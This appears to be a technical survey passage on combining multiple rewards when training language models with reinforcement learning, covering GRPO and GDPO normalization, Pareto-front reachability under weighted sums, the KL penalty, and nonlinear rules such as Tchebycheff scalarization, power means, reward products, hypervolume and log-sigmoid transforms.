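Ye and colleagues trained an image-captioning model on three rewards, for accuracy, completeness and language quality. On a benchmark for accurate and complete captions, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with each reward normalized separately, and 38.0 after training on the summed rewards. Both ablations used equal weights on the main rewards, so neither tested a summed reward with weights adjusted for the difference in spread.

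Separate normalization does not prevent every collapse. Joarder and colleagues also needed a penalty on a small set of tokens to keep training stable. Without that penalty, the same model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

### The cost of a different objective

GDPO achieves its balance by changing what the model optimizes. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that its updates follow the gradient of

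$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\right]$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ among the responses to prompt $x$. The derivation leaves out the KL penalty and treats the standard deviations as constants during each update. The word "weight" can therefore refer to two different quantities, which the table shows up to a factor that all rewards share:

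| Method | Multiplier on the raw reward | Approximate influence on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize (GRPO) | $w_k$ | $w_k \sigma_k(x)$ |
| Normalize, then add (GDPO) | $w_k / \sigma_k(x)$ | $w_k$ |

A developer can fix the exchange rate between the rewards or their influence on training, but not both unless the standard deviations are equal. If both rewards are in meaningful units, such as dollars, GDPO will distort the exchange rate. If the units are largely arbitrary, as with rewards learned from preferences, this distortion may matter little. Even then, GDPO's exchange rate differs from prompt to prompt and shifts as the model learns, so the trained model may not be the optimum $\pi_w$ of the stated weighted sum.

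The shift can be large when nearly all responses already satisfy one objective. If half of a group of 16 responses to a mathematics problem are correct and 15 stay within the length limit, the standard deviations are 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length. With equal weights of 1, GDPO lowers a response's advantage by 1.9 points for a wrong answer and by 4 points for exceeding the length limit. This may help explain why GDPO reduced overlong responses so reliably.

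With continuous rewards, the same effect can amplify noise. If three harmless answers get harmlessness scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, normalization turns them into −1, 0 and 1, the same values it gives for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but it is far too small to prevent this (Olaleye and colleagues used 0.0001). Normalization removes a reward from the weighted sum only when every answer in the group gets exactly the same score.

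GRPO has a similar problem when every response in a group fails on the main reward. Only the minor reward then varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight the developer gave it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this cancellation with a small extra reward for language-model agents. Training collapsed at every coefficient tested across a tenfold range.

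One compromise is to normalize each reward by its standard deviation over the whole batch, so that the rewards trade off at the same rate for every prompt in the batch. In a small test with two rewards, Olaleye and colleagues found that this led to slightly lower training rewards than GDPO.

Olaleye and colleagues are mainly concerned with correlation between rewards. When two rewards rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts their shared variation twice, even if each reward is normalized separately. They tried to remove this overlap by decorrelating the normalized rewards before adding them. With three or four rewards, this gave higher training rewards than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but slightly lower accuracy on new problems. When two rewards were almost identical, the transformation gave the one with the smaller weight a negative weight, and the model's format reward fell from 0.67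 to 0.13. It is also debatable whether shared variation needs correcting, and they acknowledge that no correction is necessary if the weights apply to the raw rewards.

Giving every reward a fixed influence can also weaken the signal from the most important one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four attempts to normalize rewards separately that failed, crashed or learned nothing, and attributes some of the failures to a diluted correctness signal. This is weak evidence, because the logs are brief and one run also ran out of memory. The collection recommends giving minor rewards only when the answer is correct.

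Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the length weight then had a more predictable effect.

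Most of this evidence comes from rewards that a program can check, but *GD²PO* (2026), which adds a filter for conflicting rewards, compares its method with GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu and colleagues implemented GDPO for three widely used training libraries, but no developer seems to have publicly reported using it to train a released model. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Liu and colleagues cite as a model trained on several rewards, uses the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

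## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Even with well-scaled rewards, changing the weights may not produce every good trade-off. In classical multi-objective optimization, a weighted sum misses parts of some Pareto fronts whatever the weights. Some papers on language models prove that weighted sums reach the whole front, while others reject weighted sums for missing parts of it. They disagree mostly because some consider single responses and others consider averages over a model's random responses.

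### Supported points

Suppose the model in the running example must give the same response every time. With weights $(w_1, 1 - w_1)$, the full answer A scores $w_1$, the refusal B scores $1 - w_1$ and the vague answer C scores 0.4. The larger of $w_1$ and $1 - w_1$ is at least 0.5, so no weights select C. But C is on the Pareto front of single responses, because neither A nor B dominates it.

A point on the front is supported if it maximizes some weighted sum. A and B are supported, but C isn't. On a plot of the two rewards, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the score moves the line outward, and the best outcome is the last one it touches. C lies below the segment from A to B, so whatever the weights, the line reaches A, B or both after it passes C. If C scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the segment, and any $w_1$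 between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) argues geometrically that a sweep over the weights finds all parts of a front only if the front is convex, meaning here that it has no dents. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the same point for neural networks that learn several tasks at once. Trying more weights doesn't find the missing parts. In the example, a finer sweep returns B many times and then A many times.

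### Averages over random responses

A language model samples its responses, so its expected rewards can be any weighted average of the responses' reward vectors. In the running example, these averages fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. The Pareto front is the edge from A to B, and C lies below it. The triangle is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so its front has no dents and every point on the front is supported.

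The same holds when a policy makes a sequence of decisions, as a language model does when it writes one token at a time. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable values form a convex set if the policy may choose its actions at random. They point out that researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade, citing the surveys by Roijers and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues as examples.

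*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper result for problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. The achievable values then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights. The paper also shows that if only deterministic policies are allowed, which always take the same action in the same situation, weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal ones, just as they miss C.

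The theorem has limited practical use because a supported point can be very hard to select. At equal weights, every mixture of A and B scores 0.5, so training does not favor the even mixture over A alone. At any other weights, only A or only B is optimal. Lu and colleagues give this as one reason why algorithms based on weighted sums find so few trade-offs in practice. The other is that most reinforcement-learning algorithms favor deterministic policies, which excludes nearly all of the front.

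### Panacea's proof

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, proved a version of the result for language models. Their method trains one model that takes the weights as input, and their theorem states that this model recovers the entire Pareto front. It rests on two assumptions. The model must reach the maximum of the weighted objective for every preference vector, and it must be able to represent every probability distribution over responses. The proof has four steps:

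1. Take any two policies, and follow one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. The result is again a probability distribution over responses, so the model can represent it.
2. The mixture's score on each objective is the same mixture of the two policies' scores. The set of achievable scores is therefore convex.
3. At any boundary point of a convex set, there is a line (or a hyperplane, with more objectives) that touches the set and has all of it on one side. If the point is Pareto optimal, the direction perpendicular to this line has no negative components. Rescaled to sum to 1, it is a preference vector for which the point is optimal.
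4. Training maximizes the average of the weighted objective over random preference vectors. If the model were suboptimal for more than a negligible share of them, this average could still rise. At the maximum, the model is therefore optimal for almost every preference vector.

A single model can reproduce the mixture in step 1 by averaging the two policies' next-token probabilities, with more weight on the policy that is more likely to have generated the text so far.

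Step 2 is exact for expected rewards, but Zhong and colleagues also state it for the KL-penalized reward, the log-likelihood used in imitation training, and the DPO objective, where the equality fails. With β = 0.1 in the running example, the penalized helpfulness is 0.89 for always giving A and −0.11 for always giving B. These average to 0.39, but the even mixture scores 0.46 because it is closer to the reference model. The error is harmless for the KL-penalized reward and the log-likelihood, since a mixture that does better than the lemma claims can't create a dent in the front. Mixing probabilities doesn't guarantee this for DPO, but averaging the two policies' log-probabilities does, so the conclusion still holds with a different kind of mixture.

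The "almost every" in step 4 matters more. Without a KL penalty, a model could be optimal for every preference vector except (0.5, 0.5) and still produce only A and B. That vector is a negligible share of the simplex, but the points on the front between A and B are optimal only for that vector. The KL penalty prevents this problem by giving each preference vector a unique optimum that changes continuously with the weights, so the theorem is much stronger for KL-penalized objectives than for rewards alone.

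### Four different sets

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, calling linear scalarization "fundamentally unsuitable" when the true front is concave. It illustrates the problem with the reward scores of individual training examples. The objection is correct for selecting training data by weighted score, which would never pick responses like C. But the paper's formal objective is the expected reward of a policy, and the expected rewards achievable across all stochastic policies form a convex set.

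Their own method selects examples that lie close to a ray in reward space, which runs from the point with the highest score on each objective through a compromise point that depends on the weights. In the running example with equal weights, the ray runs from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and passes through C. A model fine-tuned on C would fall short of the front of averages, though a developer who cares about each individual response may still prefer it. The method beat five baselines on two alignment tasks, but it also trains in two stages on small, selected datasets, so the comparison can't show that dents caused the baselines' weaker results.

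A network's limited size can also keep weighted sums from reaching some trade-offs. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) analyzes a linear network that compresses its input into $q$ shared features and predicts $k$ quantities from them. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model could, and the front is a single point. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for the features. For $q = 1$ and $q = k - 1$, the achievable outcomes form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and a Pareto-optimal point can lie in a valley where several of them meet. In the paper's example with three tasks and one feature, weighted sums do not reach a point that balances all three tasks.

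Hu and colleagues suggest randomizing as a remedy, and Zhong and colleagues adapted this argument to get their convexity lemma. The two papers therefore agree about the mathematics, although Hu et al. is known for showing that weighted sums fail and Zhong et al. for showing that they succeed. The table lists the cases.

| Set of outcomes | Can its front have dents? | Do weighted sums reach the whole front? |
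|---|---|---|
| Single responses to one prompt | Yes | No, they miss C |
| Deterministic policies | Yes | Not in general |
| All stochastic policies | No | Yes, but one preference vector can tie a whole edge |
| Policies that one finite network can represent | Possibly | Unknown for language models |

A deployed model that samples its responses is a stochastic policy, so the convexity theorem describes the ideal case if the developer judges the model by average reward. A model that always picks the most likely next token is deterministic, but evaluations average over many prompts, which removes much of the difficulty. Suppose a second prompt carries little risk, so that a full answer scores (1, 0) and a refusal only (0, 0.25). With weights (0.3, 0.7), the best policy refuses the original prompt and answers the new one, which gives an average of (0.5, 0.5) without any randomness. Any $w_1$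 between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the same result. With thousands of prompts that differ in risk, a sweep over the weights would change the model's behavior on a few prompts at a time.

### What trained models reach

Strictly speaking, every deployed model belongs in the last row of the table. Zhong and colleagues justify their assumption that a model can represent all distributions by citing language models' strong representation ability. The assumption is plausible for one prompt, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that produces the right mixture on one prompt may disturb the mixture on another.

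Training may also fail to find the optimum. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) analyzes small KL-regularized updates on a weighted sum. To a first approximation, the reward for objective $m$ rises only if

$$\sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j) > 0$$

where the covariances are taken over the model's current responses. These responses change during training, so the same weights can improve an objective early on and degrade it later, even if the objectives don't inherently conflict on the Pareto front. Convexity guarantees that every point on the front is optimal for some weights, but it doesn't guarantee that training with those weights will reach it.

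Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on helpfulness and harmlessness, evaluated them at 11 preference vectors, and obtained smooth convex fronts. The shape is weak evidence for their theory, although they regard it as confirmation. Exact maximizers of weighted sums are always supported points, so a curve through them looks convex whether or not the true front is convex.

Their DPO experiments are more informative. They compare the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarization, a nonlinear rule that can reach dents in the front. The hypervolume, the size of the region a front dominates, was 0.322 with the weighted sum and 0.317 with the nonlinear rule for one model, and 0.337 and 0.334 for the other. If the front had a large dent, the nonlinear rule would probably have done better. However, a shallow dent would hardly change the hypervolume, and these fronts plot accuracy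 on preference pairs rather than the reward of generated responses.

In another experiment, the single model achieved a better front than 11 separately trained MORLHF models, which researchers usually treat as an upper bound. If each of the 11 had reached the optimum for its weights, the single model could have earned a higher weighted reward only by moving further from the reference model. More likely, at least some of the separate runs stopped short of their optimum. A direct test for dents in the front would use a method other than a weighted sum to look for models in a gap between neighboring weighted-sum runs. Such models would indicate a dent if none of these runs dominated them and more finely spaced weights never reached them.

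### Weights of zero

A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better on every objective. This is a lower standard than Pareto optimality. If an objective has a weight of zero, maximizing the weighted sum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, because training can miss an improvement on that objective that would make no other objective worse.

For stochastic policies, Qiu and colleagues prove that sweeping over strictly positive weights yields exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, and that allowing zero weights yields exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones. Panacea overlooks this difference in step 3 of its proof, where it equates the Pareto front with all outcomes that are optimal for some weights, even if some of those weights are zero. With two objectives, the problem affects the two ends of the sweep, where one weight is zero. Developers often include these endpoints.

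Exact optimality is a demanding standard for a trained model. Drago and colleagues also use an approximate version, in which a policy is ε-Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it by more than ε on every objective.

### β as a second control

The policy $\pi_w$ maximizes the weighted reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This is a weighted sum of $M + 1$ objectives, the $M$ rewards and closeness to the reference model, with β as the weight on closeness. $\pi_w$ is therefore Pareto-optimal for all $M + 1$ objectives, but not necessarily for the rewards alone. Another policy may well score higher on every reward, but it must be further from the reference model.

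For the running example, the table gives the expected (helpful, harmless) rewards of the exact optimum:

| β | $w$ = (0.5, 0.5) | $w$ = (0.6, 0.4) | $w$ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.47, 0.47) | (0.50, 0.43) | (0.64, 0.31) |
| 0.1 | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.83, 0.15) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.01 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |

On the Pareto front of rewards alone, the two numbers add up to 1. With β = 1, the policy changes gradually with the weights but never reaches this front, and even a weight of 1 on helpfulness raises helpfulness only to 0.64. With β = 0.01, the policy is almost on the front, but a small change in the weights moves it from the even mixture to A alone. This is the near-deterministic limit that Gans studied. Making β very small therefore brings back the problem that almost all weights lead to a corner.

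Lu and colleagues deliberately create this smoothing by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, to every objective. They prove that each preference vector with positive weights then has one optimal outcome, which varies continuously with the weights. A KL penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus when the reference model gives all responses equal probability, as in the running example. On a simulated hopping robot, larger bonuses made learning faster and more stable, but the largest of the four they tried reduced final performance.

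*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that sweeping the weights reaches the whole Pareto front when each objective includes its own KL penalty. Evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced points on the front. However, this front consists of penalized scores, and the same policies might not form a front when compared on rewards alone.

One policy in a sweep can dominate another on both rewards. Suppose a prompt has two responses, which score (0.2, 1) and (0, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1 and all the weight on helpfulness, the trained policy gives the better response 55% of the time. With all the weight on harmlessness, it does so 73% of the time, because the harmlessness reward is larger relative to the KL penalty. The policy trained only for harmlessness is therefore both more harmless and more helpful.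 The policy trained only for helpfulness stays closer to the reference model, so neither policy is a mistake.

Developers can also vary β on its own. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps β to map the trade-off between reward and KL for several methods on three datasets. Its method, DAR, got higher rewards at a lower KL on all three. But DAR's KL partly measures the distance from its own current policy instead of the starting model, so it isn't fully comparable with the other methods' KL.

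Finding the full range of trade-offs would require sweeping both $w$ and β, and just 11 preference vectors with five values of β require 55 training runs. Most developers fix β and vary only the weights. When two methods are compared this way, the one with the better reward front may only have moved further from the reference model, so a fair comparison should report each policy's KL divergence alongside its rewards.

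## Nonlinear ways to combine rewards

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether a developer adds up each response's rewards and then averages the totals, or averages each reward first and then adds. With a nonlinear rule $u$ the order matters, because training can maximize either of two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(r(x,y))\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad u\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\big)$$

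The expression on the left is an average of utilities, and the one on the right is the utility of averages. Tchebycheff scalarization shows how far apart they can be. It measures how far each reward falls short of an ideal point $z$, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimizes the largest result:

$$\min\; \max_k\; w_k\,(z_k - r_k)$$

In the running example, take the ideal point (1, 1) and equal weights. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both the full answer A and the refusal B, and 0.3 for the vague answer C. If we judge each response separately, C is best, as with maximizing the lower score. If we average the rewards first, the even mixture of A and B is best, with a shortfall of 0.25.

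A rule applied to each response separately produces a scalar reward, so PPO can maximize it without changes. The optimal policy has the same formula as before, with $u(r)$ in place of $w \cdot r$. But training this way can lower the average reward on every objective. With β = 0.1, training on the Tchebycheff rule response by response gives C a probability of 79%, and the average rewards fall to (0.42, 0.42) from the untrained reference model's (0.47, 0.47).

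When the rule applies to averages, no response has a score of its own, because the value of one more harmless answer depends on how harmless the model's other answers are. Write $J_k$ for the average of reward $k$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla u(J) = \sum_k \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}\, \nabla J_k$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient for a weighted sum whose weights change with the averages, so the training code must keep estimates of those averages. If $u$ is concave, as it is for all the single-policy rules below, the final policy is also optimal for a weighted sum with the final weights. MORLHF could therefore reach the same policy with the right $w$ and β, provided the model can represent any distribution over responses. A nonlinear rule on averages may make a trade-off easier to find, but under that assumption it doesn't produce any trade-offs that a weighted sum can't.

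### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization can select any point on the Pareto front, including points where the front dents inward. If a Pareto-optimal outcome $J$ is below the ideal point $z$ on every objective, weights proportional to $1/(z_k - J_k)$ make all its weighted shortfalls equal. Any outcome with a smaller maximum weighted shortfall would then have to be better than $J$ on every objective, which is impossible because $J$ is Pareto-optimal. If the model must always give the same response, Tchebycheff scalarization selects C for any $w_1$ between 0.375 and 0.625, whereas a weighted sum never selects it.

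For random policies, where weighted sums already cover the front, Qiu and colleagues recommend the Tchebycheff rule because its weights give better control. In the running example without a KL penalty, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness gives average rewards of exactly (0.6, 0.4), and a weight of 0.8 gives (0.8, 0.2). A weighted sum selects only A in both cases. With β = 0.1, moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.58 under the Tchebycheff rule and to 0.83 under the weighted sum.

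This control depends on the ideal point. If the developer overestimates the best possible helpfulness and uses (2, 1), the rule with equal weights always gives A instead of the even mixture, because helpfulness appears to fall far short of its ideal.

The largest shortfall is also awkward to optimize, since its gradient jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. The largest of several numbers equals their largest weighted average, so Qiu and colleagues introduce a second set of weights and alternate between updating the weights and updating the policy. They prove that the amount of data needed to get within ε of the optimum grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A variant explores once and can then compute policies for any number of preference vectors without collecting more data. These guarantees cover problems with finitely many states and actions.

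A further weakness is that the rule ignores every objective except the worst. With the ideal point (1, 1) and equal weights, outcomes of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) tie, although the latter dominates. The smooth version removes such ties:

$$\min\; \mu \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(z_k - J_k)}{\mu}\right)$$

The smooth version counts every shortfall but gives the largest the most weight. For a model that always gives A, with equal weights and μ = 0.1, 99% of the gradient's weight falls on harmlessness. A smaller μ brings the rule closer to the original, and a very large μ turns it into a weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues show that the smooth version can separate Pareto-optimal policies from weakly Pareto-optimal ones by the entries of the preference vector. Outside language models, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *GraphAllocBench* to approximate fronts with dents in simulated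 city planning.

The experiments by Zhong and colleagues don't show the predicted gain in control. They tested the original rule with DPO, whose objective is an average log-probability, so its upper limit is zero. The Tchebycheff fronts were less evenly spaced than the weighted-sum fronts. On a measure of gaps where lower is better, they scored 0.95 against 0.30 for one Llama model and 0.53 against 0.36 for the other. But the weights acted on the DPO objective rather than on the plotted accuracies, so the accuracies might have been uneven even if the weights controlled the objective well.

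### Power means and projection

Power means provide a gradual transition between adding rewards up and looking only at the worst one:

$$u_p(r) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

With $p = 1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as $p$ approaches −∞ it becomes the minimum. The table gives values for the running example with equal weights:

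| $p$ | Always A | Always C | Even mixture of A and B, rule on each response | Even mixture of A and B, rule on averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| → −∞ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the rule applies to each response, C is the best choice when $p$ is below about 0.76. If it applies to averages, the even mixture beats C for every $p$.

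Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, introduce the power mean as a reward for single responses, but their method works on averages. They choose a level $c$ and define a target set of all reward vectors whose power mean is at least $c$. The aim is to bring the policy's average rewards, minus the KL penalty, as close to this set as possible. Each iteration solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem:

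1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Estimate its average rewards and average them with those of earlier iterations.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set.
4. Use the direction toward that point, rescaled to sum to 1, as the next weights.

Suppose the target is at least 0.5 on both objectives and the first policy always gives A, which scores (1, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5), so all the weight moves to harmlessness and the next policy always gives B. The two policies average (0.5, 0.5), which meets the target. The theoretical version of the method returns this mixture, and the part of its error that depends on the number of iterations $T$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

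The developer must choose $c$ carefully. With $c = 0.4$, always giving C meets the target, although the even mixture is better on both objectives. The method also needs non-negative rewards, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't guarantee.

For language models, Xiong and Singh use a cheaper version. They train one Llama-2-7B expert per objective with PPO, and then combine the experts' outputs for each new set of weights through the geometric-mean formula for $\pi_w$. No further training is necessary. They ran seven iterations, estimated the average rewards from 100 samples each time, and averaged the weights instead of the reward vectors. The table shows the final distance to the target for harmlessness and helpfulness, with $p$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.5:

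| Weights in the power mean | Projection | Same weights in a weighted sum of rewards | PPO on each response's power mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.555 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.051 | 0.079 | 1.459 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.103 | 1.314 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.800 | 1.004 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.526 |

The gains in the middle column's comparison come from choosing better weights. This version of the projection method also outputs a combination of experts for one preference vector, so a sweep over weighted sums could have found the same models. The large distances arose from using the weights of a power mean in a weighted sum, which there is no particular reason to do. For harmlessness and humor, the projection and the weighted sum were within 0.01 of each other at three of the five settings.

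The poor results in the last column have at least two causes. PPO maximized the average utility in those runs, while the distance is based on the utility of the average rewards. Xiong and Singh also replaced negative rewards with zero, which removes the learning signal wherever a reward is negative, and they suspect this hurt training.

On harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method in the limit $p$ → −∞ did better than a model trained to maximize the lower of the two rewards. The lower of its two scores was 0.03, against −0.14 for that model. On harmlessness and humor it did slightly worse, with 1.10 against 1.15.

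### Multiplying rewards

Another option is to multiply the rewards, which with a square root is the power mean for two equally weighted objectives as $p$ approaches 0. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, use this as the reward for each response:

$$W = \sqrt{U L}$$

Here $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ is the model's own "welfare", which mostly stands for the provider's interests. Both are weighted sums. In $U$, answer quality has a weight of 0.5, and the rest is for short responses and quick reasoning. In $L$, the weights are 0.4 for answer quality, 0.2 for response length and 0.4 for how well the model follows a prescribed reasoning format, in which it writes out a table of payoffs for the user and itself.

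The product is zero if either factor is zero, and it favors improving the weaker one. If $U$ is 0.16 and $L$ is 0.64, a small gain in $U$ raises $W$ four times as much as an equal gain in $L$. Since the rule applies to each response separately, the policy can't compensate for a bad answer to one user with a good answer to another, and ordinary reinforcement learning works unchanged.

Multiplying a reward by 5 multiplies every response's product by the same factor, so the ranking of responses doesn't change. This makes the product less sensitive than a weighted sum to the units of each reward. However, adding a constant to a reward can change the ranking under the product, but not under a weighted sum. In the running example, the square root of the product is 0 for A and 0.4 for C. Adding 1 to every reward changes these values to 1.41 and 1.40, which puts A ahead. The product is therefore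 a poor fit for raw Bradley-Terry scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by building $U$ and $L$ from factors with defined scales.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety prompts, with either the product or an equally weighted sum of $U$ and $L$. The table gives $U$ and $L$ on test questions:

| Task | Trained on the sum | Trained on the product |
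|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 |

On all four tasks, the model trained on the product also has a higher sum than the model trained on the sum. For mathematics, $U + L$ is 1.03 for the product-trained model and 0.92 for the sum-trained model. Apart from differences between training and test questions, this would be nearly impossible if both runs had reached their optimum at a similar distance from the reference model. So the product probably gave an easier or more useful learning signal, and the results provide little evidence about whether it reaches trade-offs that a sum cannot.

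The hypervolume was higher with the product for mathematics and ambiguous questions, but slightly lower for writing and safety. In a user study, three annotators preferred the GTAlign model to the untrained model and to one trained by imitation, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with $W$. They didn't rate the model trained on the sum.

### Hypervolume as a training objective

Hypervolume maximization trains several policies together and needs no preference vector. Each policy's scores define a box that runs from a fixed reference point to its position in reward space, and the objective is the total region the boxes cover. For two policies with scores $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ and a reference point at zero, the area is

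$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 - \min(a_1, a_2)\,\min(b_1, b_2)$$

The last term subtracts the overlap, so two similar policies cover little more area than one of them alone. In the running example, with the rule applied to average rewards, the best pair is (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), with an area of 1/3. Always giving A or always giving B adds no area here because each scores zero on one objective. If we move the reference point to (−1, −1), the best pair becomes always A and always B. The developer no longer chooses weights, but the reference point determines how extreme the policies will be.

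Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, HaM, doesn't use a policy gradient. It raises the log-probability of responses in a fixed dataset, weighted by each reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[r_k(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

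The rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Log-probabilities are negative, so HaM converts each score to $\max\{(\mathcal{L}_k + z)/z,\, 0\}$, where $z$ is a tunable constant that acts as the reference point. If $z$ is too small, the score is clipped to zero and gives no gradient. HaM therefore computes the area from weighted imitation scores, so a large area does not guarantee high rewards for the responses the model generates.

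The policies share one network and differ only in their final layer, so together they use about as much memory as a single model. Computing the exact area requires summing over all subsets of the $K$ policies, which means 31 terms for five policies and over a million for 20. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random approximation for larger sets but didn't need it.

The HaM experiments used OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They compared HaM with two baselines, a weighted sum of the same imitation scores at five preference vectors and a model that receives target rewards in its prompt. On three pairs of objectives, with three training set-ups each, HaM's front completely dominated each baseline's front in six of nine comparisons. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together, it dominated both baselines in two of three comparisons. Increasing the number of policies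 from four to eight improved HaM's front further.

Part of this advantage may come from training the policies jointly on a shared network, since the weighted-sum models were trained separately. Each plotted point is one policy's average reward on one cluster of prompts, so some of the spread reflects differences between prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues did not run MORLHF, and relied on earlier results in which the prompt-based baseline beat it. The result supports using hypervolume to get varied policies from supervised training, but it doesn't establish an advantage over reinforcement learning on a weighted sum.

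### Log-sigmoid rewards and over-optimization

Training on a learned reward eventually exploits the reward model's errors, and a nonlinear rule can limit this by making very high scores worth little. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

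The reference reward $r_k^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a response that is good enough for the prompt. The slope of $u$ with respect to the reward is almost 1 well below this level, one half at this level, and close to zero far above it.

The formula comes from defining a response as good on an objective if annotators would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this as $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the judgments on different objectives are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product, whose logarithm is $u$. With β = 1, the factor $\exp(u/\beta)$ in the optimal policy equals this probability. The independence assumption is necessary because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgments depend on one another.

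Wang and colleagues compare two responses. One beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives, and the other does so 45% of the time on one objective and 99% of the time on the other. Each response's raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to 4.39, so an equally weighted sum gives them the same reward. Under the transformed reward with β = 1, the balanced response's probability relative to its starting value is 1.8 times that of the other response.

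The rule's ranking of responses depends on the overall scale of the rewards. With reference rewards of 0.4 in the running example, A scores −1.35 and C scores −1.39. A still wins because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. If all rewards and references were ten times as large, A would score −4.02 and C would win with −1.39.

The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weighted sum and reported the best result. A response counted as a success if a larger, separately trained reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed rewards produced more successes than the weighted sum at every KL divergence.

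Wang and colleagues also applied both rules to best-of-$k$ sampling, which draws up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined score. This removes any difference in how easy the rewards are to optimize. The transformed reward still did better, as it did in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model. They attribute these gains to better balance between the rewards, since there is little over-optimization that close to the starting model. In runs that moved further away, the weighted sum's success rate fell and the gap widened sharply.

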